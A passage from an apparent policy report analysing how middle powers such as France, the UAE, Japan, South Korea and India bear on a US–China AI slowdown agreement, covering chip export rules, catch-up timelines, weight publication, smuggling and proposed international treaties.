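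A rule from November 2026 closes much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Blackwell chip has about 40,000 units, so it takes only about 300 of them to reach the threshold.

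If G42 does become American, it will literally be an extension of the United States. But the UAE has bargaining power too. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and location to win concessions. A US government that wants Emirati money and support against Iran would risk losing them if it cut off chips over a slowdown agreement. The chips already installed would also keep running.

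### American investment and alliances

Washington has less leverage through investment than through chips. Brookings describes Mistral's growing reliance on Microsoft for money and customers, but a minority investor cannot order Mistral to stop a training run. Mistral can also raise capital elsewhere, which is much easier than replacing Nvidia's chips. Just Security reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, recently put more money into a Paris data centre built around Mistral.

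Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for military protection as well as chips. Both joined the American-led alliance Pax Silica before the EU did. Brookings reports that Reuters saw a draft State Department letter saying that alliance members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the wording could also cover a group that Japan and South Korea set up with Europe. It is unclear whether the State Department sent the letter.

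If the United States signed a slowdown agreement and asked Japan and South Korea to observe it, both would probably agree, because refusing would risk their access to the Nvidia chips that Noetra and South Korea's frontier programme need.

Beijing has less control over the countries that use its models. It could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, but it can't withdraw copies that developers in Tokyo or Abu Dhabi already have. Its new World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of the main third-tier developers comes from the countries named in the article. Kazakhstan joined and also signed up to Pax Silica, so membership is weak evidence that a country has chosen a side.

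### Whether an ally's progress helps Washington

An ally's progress can count as an American gain in the contest with China. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States needs computing capacity in partner countries to outscale China, so on this view chips in Abu Dhabi strengthen the American side almost as much as chips in Texas.

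Security officials can see the same progress as a loss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected, which added to fears of AI-driven cyberattacks. The Japanese product was probably Sakana's Fugu, which had launched that month and got its results mainly from American models. If so, the officials were partly worried about American capability reaching more users.

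Both views can be right, because an ally can help deter China and still be careless with a dangerous model. Either way, Beijing has good reason to count the ally's progress as a loss. It could also suspect American companies of moving forbidden research to Abu Dhabi or Tokyo during a slowdown. To remove that suspicion, Washington would have to bring its partners into the agreement, and its control over their chips would help it persuade them to join.

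### The case that the followers are independent

The best evidence of independence comes from the chip supply chain. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory and materials that American chip companies need. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and the UAE got most of what it wanted on chips.

Such countries could undermine an agreement by continuing to train models while it is in force, or by hosting researchers who want to escape it. They could also join it and help monitor chips. Little so far suggests that they could broker one, and the September dialogue was between Washington and Beijing alone.

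The United States and China would each be wrong to treat the third tier as a single bloc, because its model developers are better described as dependent and its chip suppliers as independent. South Korea has both, since LG trains its models on American chips that may contain Korean memory.

### How long a slowdown could last

Amodei's proposal is much milder than a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and supports coordination with China while keeping export controls. The plan, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future frontier models.

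A wait of 60 to 90 days would not let a third-tier developer catch up. The best third-tier models trail by about seven months, which is eight points on the ECI at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Even if the frontier did not advance during the wait, a follower improving at that pace would gain only two to three and a half points, and one improving twice as fast would gain at most seven.

But the waits would recur with each new model, so their effects would add up. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027. In its median result, AI that can fully automate AI research arrives about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work arrives three and a half to five months later. These estimates are very uncertain, but even a five-month delay is shorter than the lag of the best third-tier models.

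Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trailed the frontier by 4.4 months when it came out, so American companies could lose their whole lead over China if a five-month delay applied only to them. Amodei's plan therefore depends much more on Chinese participation than on French or Korean participation.

The proposal may also have a gap. The rule as quoted would not restrict a developer whose model is half a year behind, because that isn't a frontier model. If Anthropic sold its new model during the wait, engineers at Mistral might be able to use it for their own research before Anthropic's engineers could. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover customers as well.

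Longer slowdowns are harder to protect. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before this plan, he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from advanced AI. The time until a follower reaches the leaders is

months = 12 × gap in points / (follower's yearly pace − leaders' yearly pace).

With a gap of eight points, the results are:

| Follower's pace (points a year) | Leaders stop completely | Leaders slow to 7 points a year |
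|---|---|---|
| 9, Mistral's pace from July 2024 to April 2026 | 11 months | 4 years |
| 14, the frontier's pace since late 2024 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 28, double that pace | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |

The middle row is the best guess, because Mistral clearly sped up with Large 4. The four-year figure is sensitive to small changes in Mistral's pace. It would fall to less than three years if Mistral improved by ten points a year instead of nine.

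A follower improving by 14 points a year would not catch up within one year if the leaders improved by at least six points. To stay ahead for two years, the leaders would need to improve by at least ten points a year. They could therefore slow by more than half for one year, but by less than a third if the slowdown lasted two years.

If the frontier has recently accelerated to 28 points a year, the leaders would have more room to slow down. They could halve their pace and still match a follower improving by 14 points a year, so the gap would stay the same.

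Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a follower that has caught up has no stronger models left to learn from. This gives the leaders some time to react. An agreement could let them resume faster development once an outside model came within, say, five ECI points of theirs. A threshold of two or three points would be too small, because the error in a single model's score is about that large.

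### Published weights and theft

Published weights would shorten these times by giving followers a better starting point. Suppose the best open-weight model is five months, or about six points, behind the leaders when they stop. A developer that adapts it and improves by 14 points a year could then catch up in five months instead of seven.

If a Chinese company published the weights of a model at the level where the leaders had stopped, every follower with enough hardware would have it the same day. A slowdown agreement would therefore have to limit the publication of weights, which would take away the fallback that many countries now rely on.

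Theft could close the gap just as quickly, and without warning. Just Security argues that protecting model weights in Gulf data centres may become harder because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there. The November export rule formally removed a licensing category for AI model weights, which Washington had already said it would not enforce. Security conditions for foreign data centres would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agreement itself.

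A country with no competitive model can still weaken an agreement by letting smuggled chips through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The range is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade data suggest that more than $3 billion worth came through Malaysia. The November rule now requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

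### Proposals for middle-power coalitions

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool large training runs, computing and data, while each country keeps control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on robots and industrial systems, starting with Noetra, and use government purchasing to create a market. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) similarly prefers small partnerships built on complementary strengths over attempts at full independence.

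Money and trust are the main obstacles. Brookings thinks a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funding instruments could plausibly provide tens of billions. EU members compete over where to put data centres, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other on technology transfer. Washington might respond by attaching conditions to chip sales or using its security ties to discourage members.

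A more ambitious plan is a joint laboratory. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", including European countries, could build frontier models together within a few years by pooling computers and calling leading researchers home. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those 87 presumably work for American companies and may not want to leave.

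Computing power would also fall short at first. Mistral's current chips and those planned for South Korea's frontier programme and Noetra add up to about 41,000, and Noetra's data centre does not open until June 2028. Even if all 41,000 worked together for 60 days, they would perform roughly 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations at Blackwell speeds, less than 40% of the estimate for Grok 4. Adding G42's 35,000 chips would raise the total to about 70% of that estimate.

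A joint laboratory would make a US–China slowdown harder if it stayed outside the agreement, because it would be a stronger follower than any of its members alone. If it joined, it could make a slowdown easier, since the two countries would have to negotiate with one organisation instead of five or six.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and respond to dangerous research with sanctions that escalate to full economic isolation. As more countries joined, each superpower could hurt the other by joining too, so their rivalry might give them a reason to cooperate.

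The population requirement makes India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, almost indispensable. Together, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily meet the economic condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people.

The threats are harder to believe. Most of these countries buy their best chips from the United States, so an embargo could hurt them more than it hurt the US economy. The proposal also gives members a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous research, but few governments would use force against a nuclear power to stop a training run. Even complete isolation may fail, according to the proposal, once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close. The plan is most useful early, when the threatened penalty is lost trade and neither superpower is sure of winning.

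### Which states would have to sign first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a full agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. In a later explanation, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as other key members because of their role in making chips, and says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips also join.

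Those principles and the measured lags suggest the following order:

| State | Main reason | When it would need to join |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | They build the leading models | At the start |
| Taiwan and the Netherlands | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and ASML makes the machines it needs | At the start |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory, and its best model trailed by six months | At the start |
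| Japan | It supplies chip materials and equipment, and plans a large data centre | At the start for export controls, before June 2028 for training limits |
| United Arab Emirates | It may soon have far more chips than other third-tier countries | At the start, if the promised chips arrive |
| France | Mistral trails by about eight months | Within about six months |
| India | Its own models trail by about two years | Within a year or two, sooner if developers keep publishing strong weights |

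Taiwan's membership would be awkward because Beijing considers the island part of China and would not sign a treaty with it as a state. Washington could instead bind TSMC through its existing export rules, which cover some foreign products made with American technology.

MIRI expects outsiders to cause trouble even if they never build a dangerous model. They could attract researchers, host secret projects for members, or undercut companies that have to pay for safety checks. MIRI thinks research in countries with few chips could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, but only after many years. Given how little computation Large 4 needed, "many years" seems too optimistic an estimate for outsiders to reach the level where the leaders stopped. It seems more plausible for going beyond that level.

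MIRI would persuade countries to join by offering access to shared computing and having richer members pay much of the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if they came close to superintelligence, cyberattacks or the seizure of their hardware. The threat of seizure is not very credible against France or India, which both have nuclear weapons. Shared computing is a better incentive, especially for India, where Sarvam had to build its models with a small fraction of the computation that Mistral used.
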